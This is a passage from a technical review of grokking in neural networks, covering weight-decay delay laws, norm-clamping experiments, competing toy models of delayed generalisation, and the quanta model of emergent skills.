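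The runs with very weak decay provide little evidence either way. None of the networks with decay of 0.01 or less grokked within 15,000 steps. Truong and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a gap between the two norms. But with a norm ratio like those in the table, the formula gives a delay of about 100,000 steps at a decay of 0.01, so those runs were too short to show whether a gap would have opened.

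The March paper also forecasts the delay by fitting a curve to the network's norm over the 50 to 100 steps after memorisation and extrapolating to the norm's final value. Over 60 random starts at a single setting, the average error was 34.6%, and 57 of the forecasts were too long. The delays varied by only about 19% from one start to another, so always guessing the average of a few earlier runs would have given an error of roughly 15%.

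In May 2026, Truong, Truong and colleagues improved their predictions in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*. They replaced $V_{\text{post}}$ with the squared norm at which networks grok, and multiplied the contraction rate by a correction for AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay that they used. They fitted both constants at one setting and then predicted the delays in 26 runs with other learning rates and strengths of weight decay. The average error was 17.7% over a 41-fold range of delays, close to the variation of about 20% among runs that differed only in their random starts. Over a wider set of 46 runs, which included other moduli and a network without attention, the average error was 23.3%, and for modulus 53 the error reached 67%.

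These are real forecasts that use two fitted constants and one quantity, $V_{\text{mem}}$, measured before grokking. They support the idea that weight decay sets the timing of grokking. They are weaker evidence about the role of the norm, because the norm at grokking was a fairly stable fraction of the norm at memorisation. Most of the 41-fold range must therefore come from the factor $1/(\eta\lambda)$, which also appears in ridge regression. A formula with that factor and a single fitted constant would probably have done nearly as well. The correction for AdamW was about 0.25, so the norm shrank four times more slowly than it would from decay alone, and no one has yet derived that number from theory.

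### The same clock with a different threshold

Weight decay can determine how long generalisation is delayed even if no particular weight norm triggers it. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, wrote an equation for the margin, which is how far the right answer's score exceeds those of the other answers on unseen questions. The network generalises when the margin reaches some value $\delta$.

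The argument starts from a peculiarity of modular addition. For an odd modulus $p$ there are $(p-1)/2$ frequencies of rotation that a network can use to add, and in principle one is enough. Suppose that several rotations contribute equally to the margin. A network that relies on one of them needs strength $\delta$, at a cost of $\delta^2$ in squared norm. With $n$ rotations it needs strength $\delta/n$ in each, and the total cost is only $\delta^2/n$. Weight decay therefore spreads the work over as many rotations as it can, and the margin on unseen questions grows in the process. Schiffman's equation for the average margin $m$ after memorisation is

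$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \lambda\,(M-m),$$

where the limit $M$ is proportional to $p$, because each additional rotation adds to it. Starting from $m=0$, the margin reaches $\delta$ after a time

$$\tau = -\Omega\,\log\left(1-\frac{p_c}{p}\right),$$

with $\Omega$ proportional to $1/\lambda$. The constant $p_c$ is the modulus at which $M$ equals $\delta$. Below it the margin never gets there. Far above it the delay is close to $\Omega p_c/p$, so larger moduli grok sooner.

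Schiffman tested the formula on transformers with 12 random starts per setting. The delay scaled as $\lambda^{-0.95}$, close to the predicted $\lambda^{-1}$. Schiffman also fitted both constants to the delays measured at different moduli, giving $\Omega\approx3{,}800$ and $p_c\approx21$, and the curve explained 99.5% of the variance. The fitted delay drops from about 1,900 at modulus 53 to about 780 at modulus 113. Two free constants can match many smooth declining curves, so the predicted lower limit on the modulus is more distinctive. Networks with moduli 17, 13 and 11 did fail to grok within 50,000 steps, but modulus 11 has only 121 pairs, so too little data could also have caused the failure.

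Schiffman's fitted curve can be roughly compared with the delay-law runs, which used a different transformer. In those runs, the average delay fell from 2,086 steps at modulus 53 to 585 at modulus 127, a factor of 3.6. The curve gives a factor of 2.8 for the same two moduli. The delay falls as the modulus grows in both cases, but the number of training pairs also grew with the modulus, and Truong and colleagues attribute the trend to a shrinking norm ratio, which they measured. A sweep over the modulus can't show which of the two explanations is right.

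Separate evidence supports the claim about spreading. When Schiffman kept training networks on addition modulo 53 after they had grokked, the number of rotations in use climbed towards the maximum of 26. The number stayed low if weight decay was turned off after grokking. Schiffman describes the growth as unexpected, so it inspired the explanation and was not predicted by it.

### Holding the norm in place

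All the evidence so far comes from observing the norm fall, and something else may be causing the network to grok. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, published in June 2026, Truong, Doan and colleagues, from the same group as the delay law, intervened on the norm. They trained a small network without attention on addition modulo 59, first letting it train freely. Its norm rose during memorisation, then fell, and the network grokked when the norm was about 54.6. That value varied by only 1–2% when they doubled the share of data used for training, and barely changed when they changed the learning rate tenfold. It did depend on the modulus and on weight decay, ranging from about 49 under strong decay to 63 under weak decay.

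A value that consistent looks like a threshold. To find out, they clamped the norm: from a fixed step after memorisation onwards, they rescaled all the weights after every update so that the norm stayed at a chosen multiple of 54.6. The starting weights and the split of the data were the same in every condition. Each condition had 16 random starts and a budget of 30,000 steps, with these median times to grok:

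| Norm held at | Multiple of the usual norm | Steps at learning rate 0.001 | Steps at learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46.4 | 0.85 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 54.6 | 1.00 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 62.8 | 1.15 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 71.0 | 1.30 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

The 27,925 figure is slightly too low because a few of those networks had not grokked when training stopped. Within this range, raising the norm by about 50% made the delay 19 times as long.

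In a finer sweep with ten levels, the time to grok was proportional to $e^{7.64\rho}$ from 0.85 to 1.25 times the usual norm, where $\rho$ is the multiple. Each increase of 0.1 in $\rho$ therefore slightly more than doubled the time. The exponential explained 99.4% of the variance in the logarithm of the time. At 1.30, the networks grokked in about 0.69 of the time it would predict, so the growth levels off at high norms. The fit is empirical, and no theory predicted the exponential or its exponent. Separate exponential fits for moduli 41, 53, 59 and 71 gave similar exponents, between 7.1 and 7.9. At modulus 31, the networks clamped to 0.85 did not grok within the budget, which suggests that a norm can also be too small to represent the solution.

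Only a sustained change in the norm had a large effect on the time to grok. The networks clamped at 1.00 were rescaled at every step like the other clamped networks, but they grokked at about the same time as free ones, so rescaling itself doesn't slow learning. After a one-time rescaling to anywhere between 0.70 and 1.30, the norm drifted back, and the time to grok stayed within about 15% of its usual value.

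Truong and colleagues concede that, at low norms, stronger weight decay would do everything the clamp does. But they maintain that no weight decay can reach the slow, high-norm states. They base this claim on a sweep that used only decay of 1 or more, and the same paper reports that networks with decay of 0.3 grokked at a norm of about 63, which is within the range they call unreachable.

The experiment is strong evidence that the weight norm affects when this network groks. It is equally strong evidence that the norm doesn't have to reach a particular threshold first, because the networks grokked at every clamped norm (46, 55, 63 and 71). The consistent value seen in free training is then just the norm a network happens to have reached by the time it groks.

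The clamp at 1.00 also contradicts the idea that the delay is the time the norm needs to fall. Those networks were at the usual grokking norm from the moment the clamp began, so under that explanation they should have grokked almost at once, but they took as long as free networks. Something else was changing slowly while the norm was fixed, possibly the direction of the weights, meaning their sizes relative to each other. In many networks, multiplying all the weights by the same factor doesn't change the top-scoring answer, so uniform shrinkage could not turn wrong answers into right ones. In their May paper, Truong and colleagues found that networks grokked after their weights had turned about 47 degrees from their direction at memorisation, and that this turning was about four times slower than the fall of the norm.

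Linear regression also fails to explain why the clamped networks generalised. In the two-weight example, a network with zero training loss has a test error of exactly $V-2$, so holding $V$ above 2 would keep that error in place however long training went on. The clamped networks must therefore have reorganised their weights in a way that a linear model with a fixed norm cannot. Part of the difference comes from the task, because a network whose outputs are all too large can still pick the highest-scoring answer correctly but can't predict an exact number.

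The clamp experiment also changes how an earlier result can be interpreted. In the May paper, the group froze the norm of three networks at memorisation and switched off weight decay in three others. None of the six had grokked after 30,000 steps, while the untouched networks grokked within about 4,000, so the group concluded that the norm has to fall. But the norm at memorisation was more than twice the norm at grokking, far above any in the clamp experiment, and the earlier test could not distinguish a very long delay from a failure to grok. Networks at 1.30 times the usual norm had also seemed unable to grok when the group stopped training at 20,000 steps.

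How far this extends depends on the architecture. Most transformers use LayerNorm, which rescales the network's internal activity to a standard size, so the size of the weights before it hardly affects the output. In a one-layer transformer with LayerNorm, Truong and colleagues found that the total norm at grokking was no longer consistent, varying by 15–17% with the amount of training data. Only the norm of the last weight matrix, which sets the size of the final scores, remained stable. Clamping one group of weights at a time, including that matrix, changed the time to grok by at most a factor of about two.

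When they removed LayerNorm, the strong effect returned. The median time rose from 718 steps at 0.85 to 6,608 at 1.00 and 73,966 at 1.15. The growth was again exponential in this second architecture, but its exponent, 15.45, was about twice the earlier one. The explanation is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the freezing experiment in May, because the transformers there used LayerNorm and freezing the norm still appeared to stop them from grokking.

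### Networks that grok without shrinking

If the delay is the time the norm takes to fall, a network with a rising norm should have no delay. Truong and colleagues report results that fit this prediction on sparse parity, a task in which the answer depends on whether an odd number of a few chosen bits are 1. All 15 networks had a larger norm at the end of training than at memorisation, and they generalised as soon as they had memorised.

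Other researchers have seen networks grok while their weight norm grew, which the formula rules out, so a falling norm is not necessary for grokking in general. In *Progress measures for grokking on real-world tasks* (2024), Golechha reports networks that grokked handwritten digits and film reviews without weight decay while their norm increased. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025), Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau induced grokking with penalties that favour sparse or low-rank weights instead of small ones, and the norm often grew as the networks generalised. In *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023), Gromov observed grokking in two-layer networks with no regularisation.

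A suitable weight norm is not enough either. In *Grokking Tickets* (2023), Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo picked out a sparse part of a network that had grokked and trained it again. This part generalised faster than a full network with the same norm, so which connections a network has must matter, as well as the overall size of its weights.

Removing weight decay can also prevent grokking by causing numerical errors. Prieto and colleagues, in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025), found that without regularisation, a network's outputs often keep growing after it has fitted the data, until rounding errors wipe out the gradient and learning stops. In such cases weight decay helps by keeping the numbers in a workable range. A failure to grok after weight decay is switched off, as in the three networks in the May experiment, is therefore weaker evidence for the norm mechanism.

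Truong and colleagues narrow their claim in response to the counter-evidence. They say the norm controls the timing of grokking where it sets the scale of the network's outputs, and matters less under LayerNorm, under penalties on something other than the norm, or on tasks with good solutions at many norms. Their own results on sparse parity agree with the last condition. In a setting where those networks did grok late, clamping the norm had the same effect as changing the weight decay. The narrower claim is easier to defend, but it partly describes where the effect has been found so far.

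Changing the architecture gives similar evidence. In *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, Yıldırım (2026) fixed the size of a transformer's internal activity and its output matrix. The networks then learned addition modulo 113 up to about 20 times sooner, and generalised immediately even without weight decay. The same restriction did not help networks learn to combine permutations of five objects. If a network can't grow large, it may never build the memorised solution that decay would later have to remove. However, Yıldırım also sped up grokking by replacing learned attention with a plain average, so limiting size isn't the only way to shorten the delay.

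The most direct alternative to the norm as an explanation is the effective learning rate, the size of each update relative to the size of the weights. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues argued for this explanation in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025), and showed that raising the effective learning rate makes a network learn new features faster. It could explain the clamp results without any special role for the norm, because larger weights need more updates of the same size to turn by a given angle.

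The clamp experiment varied the learning rate as well as the norm. With AdamW, the size of an update is roughly proportional to the learning rate. Each update was therefore about five times larger relative to the weights at a norm of 71 and a learning rate of 0.008 than at a norm of 46.4 and a learning rate of 0.001. If only the relative size of the updates mattered, the group with the higher norm should have grokked sooner, but it took 16,893 steps and the group with the lower norm took 1,492. In this network, the norm must also affect grokking in some other way.

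The test is inconclusive for networks with LayerNorm, where the size of the weights has little influence on the output but still determines how much an update changes their direction. The effective learning rate is therefore a more natural explanation for any effect of the norm. Networks that grok without weight decay need a different kind of model, such as one in which a network first fits the data with almost fixed features and only later learns new ones.

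## What other small models produce the same delay?

Other things besides the weight norm can change slowly after a network has fitted its training data. The network may be slow to form its internal representation of the inputs, or errors may persist in directions that the training examples barely constrain. Models built on these ideas produce a delay whether or not the total norm shrinks.

### Numbers that settle into even spacing

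Liu and colleagues studied a network designed for ordinary addition. It gives each number $i$ a vector $E_i$, called its embedding, adds the two inputs' embeddings, and passes the sum to a decoder, which produces the answer. Suppose the training data include 6 + 8 but not 5 + 9. If $E_5+E_9=E_6+E_8$, the decoder receives the same vector for both questions, so it gets 5 + 9 right without having seen it. Four embeddings related in this way form a parallelogram. When all possible parallelograms are present, the embeddings lie at equal intervals along a line.

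Training creates a parallelogram when both sums are in the data, because the decoder has to give them the same answer. This holds if the decoder fits the data perfectly and never maps two different vectors to the same output, as Liu and colleagues assumed. They then dropped the decoder and let the embeddings follow gradient flow on a substitute loss,

$$\ell_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{Z\,|P|}\sum_{(i,j,m,n)\in P}\left|E_i+E_j-E_m-E_n\right|^2, \qquad Z=\sum_k |E_k|^2,$$

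where $P$ contains every pair of training sums with equal answers. The embeddings move like particles that pull on each other until the parallelograms close. Their total size $Z$ stays constant, so shrinkage plays no part.

Any irregularity in the spacing is a mixture of independent patterns, and each pattern decays exponentially at its own rate relative to the even spacing. Two patterns have a rate of zero, because shifting or stretching the whole line leaves it evenly spaced. The slowest irregularity therefore decays at the third-smallest rate, $\mu_3$, and with step size $\eta$ it shrinks by a factor of $e$ in $1/(\eta\mu_3)$ steps.

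If the data leave some other freedom, $\mu_3$ is also zero and the spacing never becomes equal. With the numbers 0 to 3, for example, the training sums 0 + 2, 1 + 1, 0 + 3 and 1 + 2 force equal spacing. Without 0 + 3, nothing determines $E_3$.

For the numbers 0 to 9, there are 55 different sums. Without fitting any parameters, Liu and colleagues calculated how often a random selection of these sums forces equal spacing, and found that the probability jumps at about 40% of the sums. In trained networks, they counted the steps until more than 95% of the possible parallelograms had formed, and this number also changed sharply at about 40%. Trained networks became faster with more data, as $\mu_3$ implies, but the number of steps did not match the prediction, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the missing decoder.

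The theory therefore predicts well whether this network can generalise, but it doesn't predict a delay after memorisation because it doesn't model memorisation. The network also adds the embeddings by design, so it only has to learn their spacing.

Liu and colleagues studied the delay by varying the training settings instead. They classed a run as grokking if training and validation accuracy both passed 90% within 100,000 steps, but at least 1,000 steps apart. When the decoder learned quickly and the embeddings changed slowly, the network memorised the training data without generalising. Grokking occurred at settings between these and the ones where networks generalised promptly. In a transformer trained on addition modulo 53, dropout, which switches off random units during training, removed the delay. These results are consistent with the delay depending on how fast the decoder learns relative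 to the embeddings, but no equation predicted the outcome.

### Two smooth decays and a threshold

A delay can also occur in a model that has no representation to discover. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, trained a linear student to copy a linear teacher on random inputs. Let $D$ be the difference between their weights. New inputs vary equally in all directions, so the test loss is simply $|D|^2$. The training inputs are a finite sample and vary more in some directions than in others. If their variance along a direction is $\nu$, gradient flow shrinks that component of $D$ as $e^{-2\eta\nu t}$. With starting losses of 1, this gives

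$$L_{\text{train}} \approx \left\langle \nu\, e^{-4\eta\nu t}\right\rangle, \qquad L_{\text{test}} \approx \left\langle e^{-4\eta\nu t}\right\rangle,$$

where the brackets denote an average over directions. A direction with small $\nu$ is slow to learn and hardly counts in the training loss, but it counts fully in the test loss.

For large random samples, the spread of $\nu$ depends only on $\gamma$, the number of input dimensions divided by the number of training examples. When $\gamma$ is below 1, the smallest variance is $(1-\sqrt\gamma)^2$. Late in training, the test loss is $1/(1-\sqrt\gamma)^2$ times the training loss, or about 380 times at $\gamma=0.9$.

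Both losses fall smoothly. The jump comes from counting an answer as correct only if its squared error is below a tolerance $\epsilon$. Because the errors follow a normal distribution, the accuracy is

$$A = \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{2L}}\right),$$

where erf is the standard error function. Accuracy is 8% when the loss is 100 times the tolerance, 68% when the two are equal, and 95% when the loss is a quarter of the tolerance. With $\gamma=0.9$, $\epsilon=0.001$ and a step size of 0.01, the formulas give 95% training accuracy at about step 2,400. Test accuracy is then about 17%, and it takes until about step 23,000 to reach 95%.

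For a very small tolerance, Levi and colleagues derived the delay

$$\Delta t \approx \frac{\ln\frac{1}{1-\sqrt\gamma}}{2\eta\,(1-\sqrt\gamma)^2}.$$

In the example this gives about 56,000 steps, so the tolerance must be smaller than 0.001 for the formula to be accurate. The loss formulas matched simulated training very closely at $\gamma=0.1$, 0.9 and 1.5, with 1,000 input dimensions and no fitted constants. They also approximated the losses of a two-layer linear network and a nonlinear one with 200 hidden units. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, some directions have no variance, and the test loss levels off at $1-1/\gamma$. Weak weight decay only about halves this remaining loss, because in those directions it shrinks the student's weights to zero instead of to the teacher's values.

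Levi and colleagues conclude that grokking in this setting is an artefact of how accuracy is defined. This is true of the jump in accuracy, but the test loss does lag behind the training loss. They did not test the model on modular arithmetic, where the highest-scoring option is taken as the answer and measuring accuracy requires no tolerance.

*On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan, 2026) reports a delay in a linear classifier that also has no tolerance. The classifier outputs the sign of $w\cdot x+b$. The best boundary in their data passes through the origin, so the bias $b$ should be zero. Early in training, all the examples contribute to the gradient on $b$. Later, almost all of it comes from the support vectors, the examples closest to the boundary. If one class has more of them, $b$ moves away from zero towards a limit of about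 $\tfrac12\ln(n_+/n_-)$, where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of support vectors in the two classes. The boundary's distance from the origin is $|b|/|w|$, so the boundary returns to the origin as the weights grow, but slowly, because they grow only like the logarithm of time.

For four different ratios of support vectors, the formula predicted biases of 0.144, 0.092, 0.049 and 0. After ten million epochs, Vedantam and colleagues measured about 0.14, 0.085, 0.045 and 0. With unbalanced support vectors, accuracy on test points very near the boundary dropped to 50% and recovered only after about a million epochs. Accuracy on ordinary test points was close to 100% within about 100 epochs. Vedantam and colleagues say they do not observe grokking in its usual form.

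They also trained a deep network to tell handwritten 4s from 9s. As predicted, the sign of its output bias followed the class with more support vectors. The size of the bias was 0.16 with one labelling and 0.11 with the other, while counting support vectors would give about 0.05 and 0.04. The experiment supports the mechanism for the bias, but it provides little evidence about delayed generalisation in deep networks because test accuracy was high throughout.

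### Features that change late

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, proposed that a network groks when it first fits its training data with the features it started with and only later learns better ones. A network is lazy when its output $f$ stays close to a linear function of its weights:

$$f(w,x) \approx f(w_0,x)+\nabla_w f(w_0,x)\cdot(w-w_0).$$

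Here $w_0$ stands for the starting weights. The gradient $\nabla_w f(w_0,x)$ acts as a fixed list of features of the input $x$, and training only changes how the model combines them. In the rich regime, training changes the features too.

Multiplying a network's output by a large factor $\alpha$ makes the network lazier. The weights need to move only about $1/\alpha$ as far to change the output by a given amount, so the network can fit the data before its features have changed much. Kumar and colleagues divided the learning rate by $\alpha^2$, which keeps the initial speed of fitting the same. Large starting weights have a similar effect to a large $\alpha$.

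How well the initial features suit the task depends on the kernel,

$$K(x,x')=\nabla_w f(w_0,x)\cdot\nabla_w f(w_0,x'),$$

which measures how much a small update on one input changes the output for another. Kernel alignment is the quantity $y^{\top}Ky/(\lVert K\rVert\,|y|^2)$, where $y$ lists the correct answers. It is high when the untrained network already treats inputs with similar answers as similar. With poor alignment, the lazy phase gives little or no generalisation, and laziness determines how long that phase lasts.

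Their main example is a two-layer network whose units compute $h+\tfrac{c}{2}h^2$, where $h$ is a weighted sum of the inputs. The target is the square of one particular weighted sum. When $c$ is small, the initial features are mostly linear and align poorly with the target. A lazy network would need a number of examples proportional to the square of the input dimension to learn the target, while a network that learns features needs a number roughly proportional to the dimension. Grokking is possible when the number of examples is between these amounts. In the experiments, networks with 50 examples failed to generalise, those with 120 grokked, and those with 500 generalised without a delay.

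For this network, Kumar and colleagues split the test loss exactly into errors from the overall size of the weights, their misalignment with the target, and leftover linear terms. During training without weight decay, the linear terms grew first and test loss rose. The weights then turned towards the target and test loss fell, while the weight norm increased. The split describes the loss for any weights but doesn't predict when they will turn.

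The stronger evidence comes from interventions. Changing $\alpha$ alone removed the delay on handwritten digits, with the starting norm unchanged, and nearly removed it in the one-layer transformer of Nanda and colleagues. To vary alignment, Kumar and colleagues replaced the labels with patterns that are progressively harder to fit with the initial kernel. The network generalised immediately on the easiest pattern, grokked on the 70th and never generalised on the 100th.

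The transformer is also a problem for the account, because its loss quickly diverged from that of its linearised version, yet it still grokked. Kumar and colleagues concluded that the transition from lazy to rich training is sufficient but not necessary for delayed feature learning. *Two Speeds of Learning*, published in May 2026, proposes a more gradual version, in which features change slowly throughout training and the final layer remains biased towards the training data until the features are good enough. Xu and colleagues wrote that many experiments support the lazy-to-rich account, but that nobody had rigorously proved that the transition causes grokking.

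Bordelon, Kumar and colleagues came closer to a theory of the timing in *Asymptotic Dynamics for Delayed Feature Learning in a Toy Model* (2024). They took the same network and let the input dimension and the number of examples grow together, with the number of hidden units $N$ fixed. In this limit, averages over the many weights become predictable, and a method from physics called dynamical mean-field theory gives equations for them. With $\gamma$ again the number of input dimensions per example, the leading term of the gap between the losses is

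$$L_{\text{test}}(t)-L_{\text{train}}(t) \approx \frac{2\alpha\gamma}{N}\sum_{i,j}\int_0^t R_{ij}(t,s)\,C_{ij}(t,s)\,ds.$$

$R_{ij}(t,s)$ is the effect that a change to unit $j$'s weights at time $s$ still has on unit $i$'s weights at time $t$. $C_{ij}(t,s)$ measures the similarity between the training signals to these units at the two times, averaged over examples. Together they describe what the network retains from having seen the same examples before. With unlimited fresh data, $\gamma$ goes to zero and the gap disappears. Laziness enters the equations through $\alpha$, and alignment enters through the effect of $c$ on the training signals.

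A very small $\alpha$ removes the gap without making learning quick. If $A_0$ is the initial overlap between the weights and the target, both losses start to fall only after a time of about

$$t \approx \frac{2}{3c}\ln\frac{1}{\alpha A_0}.$$

This is the logarithmic wait at a saddle that weights multiplying each other produce.

Bordelon and colleagues compared solutions of the full equations with the losses of trained networks that had two hidden units and 3,500 input dimensions. The theory captured the effects of repeating data and of varying $\alpha$ up to 0.1. They plotted no theoretical curve for their example of a delay lasting thousands of epochs, which used $\alpha=0.5$. The gap formula is an approximation for plentiful data, where the gap is small. It gives the size of the gap at each moment, not the length of the delay.

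### A useful feature among useless ones

*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) gives an explicit formula for the delay. Each example has a label $y$ of 1 or −1, a core feature equal to $gy$, and $d$ nuisance features that are pure noise. The core feature always reveals the label, but its strength $g$ is small. The model multiplies the core feature by two weights, $u$ and $v$, and adds a sum of the nuisance features weighted by $w$. The core feature therefore contributes $\theta y$ to the output, where $\theta=guv$ should reach 1.

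If $u$ and $v$ start equal, gradient flow with weight decay $\lambda$ gives

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=2g\theta\,(1-\theta-a\cdot w)-2\lambda\theta, \qquad \frac{dw}{dt}=(1-\theta)\,a-(B+\lambda I)\,w.$$

The vector $a$ records the accidental correlations between noise and labels in the training data, $B$ is the covariance of the noise, and $I$ is the identity matrix. With a weak signal, the nuisance weights settle quickly while $\theta$ hardly moves. For $n$ examples and $\gamma=d/n$ below 1, they explain a fraction $\gamma$ of whatever the core has not yet explained. The slow equation is then

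$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=2g(1-\gamma)\,\theta\,(1-\beta-\theta), \qquad \beta=\frac{\lambda}{g(1-\gamma)},$$

which is the logistic equation again, with weight decay lowering the final value.

Test accuracy depends on the size of $\theta$ relative to the noise from the nuisance weights. With $\gamma=0.9$, for example, 95% accuracy requires $\theta$ to reach $\delta\approx0.83$. Starting from $\theta_0$, the time this takes is approximately

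$$T=\frac{1}{2g(1-\gamma)(1-\beta)}\ln\frac{(1-\theta_0-\beta)\,\delta}{\theta_0\,(1-\beta-\delta)}.$$

For $g=0.01$, $\theta_0=0.1$ and no weight decay, $T$ is about 1,900. Well before then, the nuisance features raise training accuracy above 99.9%, while test accuracy is still about 51%. As $\theta$ rises from 0.1 to 1, $u^2+v^2$ grows from 20 to 200. This is far more than the nuisance weights lose, so the model's total norm increases as it generalises.

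Gning and Dohmatob proved that the outcome depends on $\gamma$ and on weight decay as follows, for accuracy targets too high to reach in the fast phase:

| Nuisance features per example | Weight decay | Core contribution $\theta$ | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | $\beta<1-\delta$ | Rises past $\delta$ | Reaches the target late |
| Below 1 | $\beta>1-\delta$ | Stops short of $\delta$ | Never reaches the target |
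| Approaching 1 | Weak | Approaches 1 | Reaches the target after a further delay |
| Approaching 1 | Strong | Approaches 1 | Never reaches the target |

The further delay arises because the nuisance weights become very large when $d$ is close to $n$, so even a small remaining error in $\theta$ leaves too much noise in the answers. When there are more nuisance features than examples, the nuisance features can fit the labels exactly. This leaves no error to train the core, and test accuracy ends at chance.

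Gning and Dohmatob tested the formula by training this same model on data from the same distribution, for instance with 400 examples and 360 nuisance features. The measured times grew in proportion to $\ln(1/\theta_0)$ and agreed with the predictions, which used no fitted constants. This confirms the approximations in the derivation, but it doesn't show that other networks work this way. The model is given the useful feature, whereas a network learning modular addition has to build it. Gning and Dohmatob say the next step is to study networks that must discover their features.

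### Where the models disagree

All four models can produce a late rise in generalisation, so the curve alone can't distinguish them. They differ more in how the delay should respond when someone changes the training conditions:

| Change | Liu and colleagues | Levi and colleagues | Kumar and colleagues | Gning and Dohmatob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger starting weights | No effect in the theory | Same as a stricter tolerance | Longer delay | Shorter delay |
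| More data | Faster, above a critical fraction | Shorter delay | Shorter delay | Shorter delay |
| More weight decay | Not in the theory | Little effect if $\gamma<1$; lower final test loss, but not zero, if $\gamma>1$ | Shorter delay | Longer delay, then failure |
| Loss instead of accuracy | Not in the theory | No jump, but a lag | Delay remains | Core still learned late |

The core-and-nuisance model and the lazy-to-rich account disagree most clearly about the effect of larger starting weights, which give the useful feature a head start in the first but keep useful features from forming in the second. Experiments on handwritten digits support the lazy-to-rich account, because Liu, Michaud and Tegmark induced grokking there by enlarging the starting weights. Nam and colleagues argue that what matters is the size of the starting weights relative to the target, so enlarging the target should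 shorten the delay as much as shrinking the weights. The lazy-to-rich account would also fit the clamp experiment, in which networks held at larger norms took longer to grok.

More data helps in every model, so that result doesn't favor any one of them. The location of the threshold is more informative. In Liu and colleagues' model, it depends on which sums are in the training set, and adding embedding dimensions would not move it. In Levi and colleagues' linear student, the number of examples has to exceed the number of input dimensions, and in Gning and Dohmatob's core-and-nuisance model, it has to exceed the number of nuisance dimensions. Near the threshold, the delay grows faster in the linear student. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes it about 50 times as long there, at a tolerance of 0.001, and about 13 times as long in the core-and-nuisance model, if the signal is weak enough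 for the formula to hold.

The core-and-nuisance model predicts that weight decay lengthens the delay, whereas the norm account predicts that decay shortens it. In the example above, decay of 0.0001 lengthens the delay from about 1,900 to 2,500, and decay of 0.001 prevents the model from ever reaching 95%. Networks trained on modular addition usually grok sooner with more decay, at least at moderate strengths, which counts against this model as a description of them. Kumar and colleagues found that raising the decay from 1 to 5 removed the delay in a transformer and that making the network lazier brought it back. They suggest that decay pushes a network out of the lazy regime. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* likewise describes the transition as later and less sharp without weight decay.

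The choice of metric affects the measured delay even where the delay is real. In the linear student, a tolerance ten times looser cuts the delay from about 20,500 steps to 9,400. In the core-and-nuisance model, lowering the accuracy target from 95% to 75% shortens it from about 1,900 to 1,450. Kumar and colleagues made a single training run on a task with numerical answers appear to grok or not by changing the tolerance, although the training and test losses fell together throughout. Xu and colleagues could likewise recover a plateau in linear regression by changing the evaluation.

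Modular addition also shows this effect to some extent. In a small network that Kumar and colleagues trained without weight decay, training accuracy became perfect at about epoch 2,000, when the training loss was about 0.06. The test loss fell past the same value between epochs 3,000 and 4,000, when test accuracy rose. But a threshold can't explain why the test loss fell so much later than the training loss.

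## Can models of separate skills explain the sudden appearance of abilities?

The models of grokking describe a network that learns one task, but a language model learns many things at once. Its overall loss falls smoothly even though some of its abilities appear abruptly. Both observations make sense if the smooth loss curve is the sum of many small, sudden drops at different times.

### Many small tasks and one smooth loss

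In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into the quanta hypothesis. They supposed that knowledge and skills come in indivisible pieces, called quanta, each of which a network has either learned or not. They also supposed that networks learn the most useful quanta first and that usefulness follows a power law. The share of examples that require the $k$-th most common quantum is proportional to $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$, for some positive $\alpha$.

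To show that such data can produce both jumps and a smooth loss, they built a task called multitask sparse parity. Each input is a string of bits. Some of the bits are flags, and exactly one flag is on, indicating which task the network should do. The other bits are random. Each task is a sparse parity problem, in which the network must determine whether the number of 1s at three positions among the random bits is odd. Each task has its own three positions, which the network has to find from examples. Task frequencies follow the power law, so some tasks come up far more often than others.

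Michaud and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on 500 of these tasks. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, generally earlier for more frequent tasks, while the average loss fell approximately as a power law in training time, data and network size. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, compared the total loss with the losses on single tasks, using 64 parity tasks. The drop in the total loss was 22.6 times as wide as the typical drop on a single task. More frequent tasks tended to be learned earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time.

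The quanta hypothesis takes the jumps for granted. It doesn't derive them from the equations of training.

### One logistic curve per skill

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, supplied such a derivation. Let $g_k$ be a function that gives the right answer to task $k$, written as 1 or −1, when flag $k$ is on, and gives 0 otherwise. Their model's output is

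$$f=\sum_k a_kb_k\,g_k,$$

and each product $R_k=a_kb_k$, called the skill strength, should reach a target, taken here to be 1. Only one $g_k$ is nonzero for any input, so the loss splits into separate terms, $\tfrac12\sum_k p_k(1-R_k)^2$, where $p_k$ is the frequency of task $k$. Under gradient flow, each skill therefore obeys the equations of the two-weight network, with a clock that runs at speed $p_k$. If both weights start equal and the product starts at $R_0$, each skill follows its own logistic curve:

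$$R_k(t)=\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1}{R_0}-1\right)e^{-2p_kt}}, \qquad t_{1/2}=\frac{\ln(1/R_0-1)}{2p_k}.$$

A skill that is ten times rarer therefore waits ten times longer and also takes ten times longer to rise. With $\alpha=0.6$, an unlimited number of skills and every weight starting at 0.01, the times are:

| Skill | Share of examples | Reaches 10% | Reaches 50% | Reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
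| 1st | 44% | 8.0 | 10.5 | 13.0 |
| 10th | 1.1% | 319 | 419 | 519 |
| 100th | 0.028% | 12,700 | 16,700 | 20,700 |

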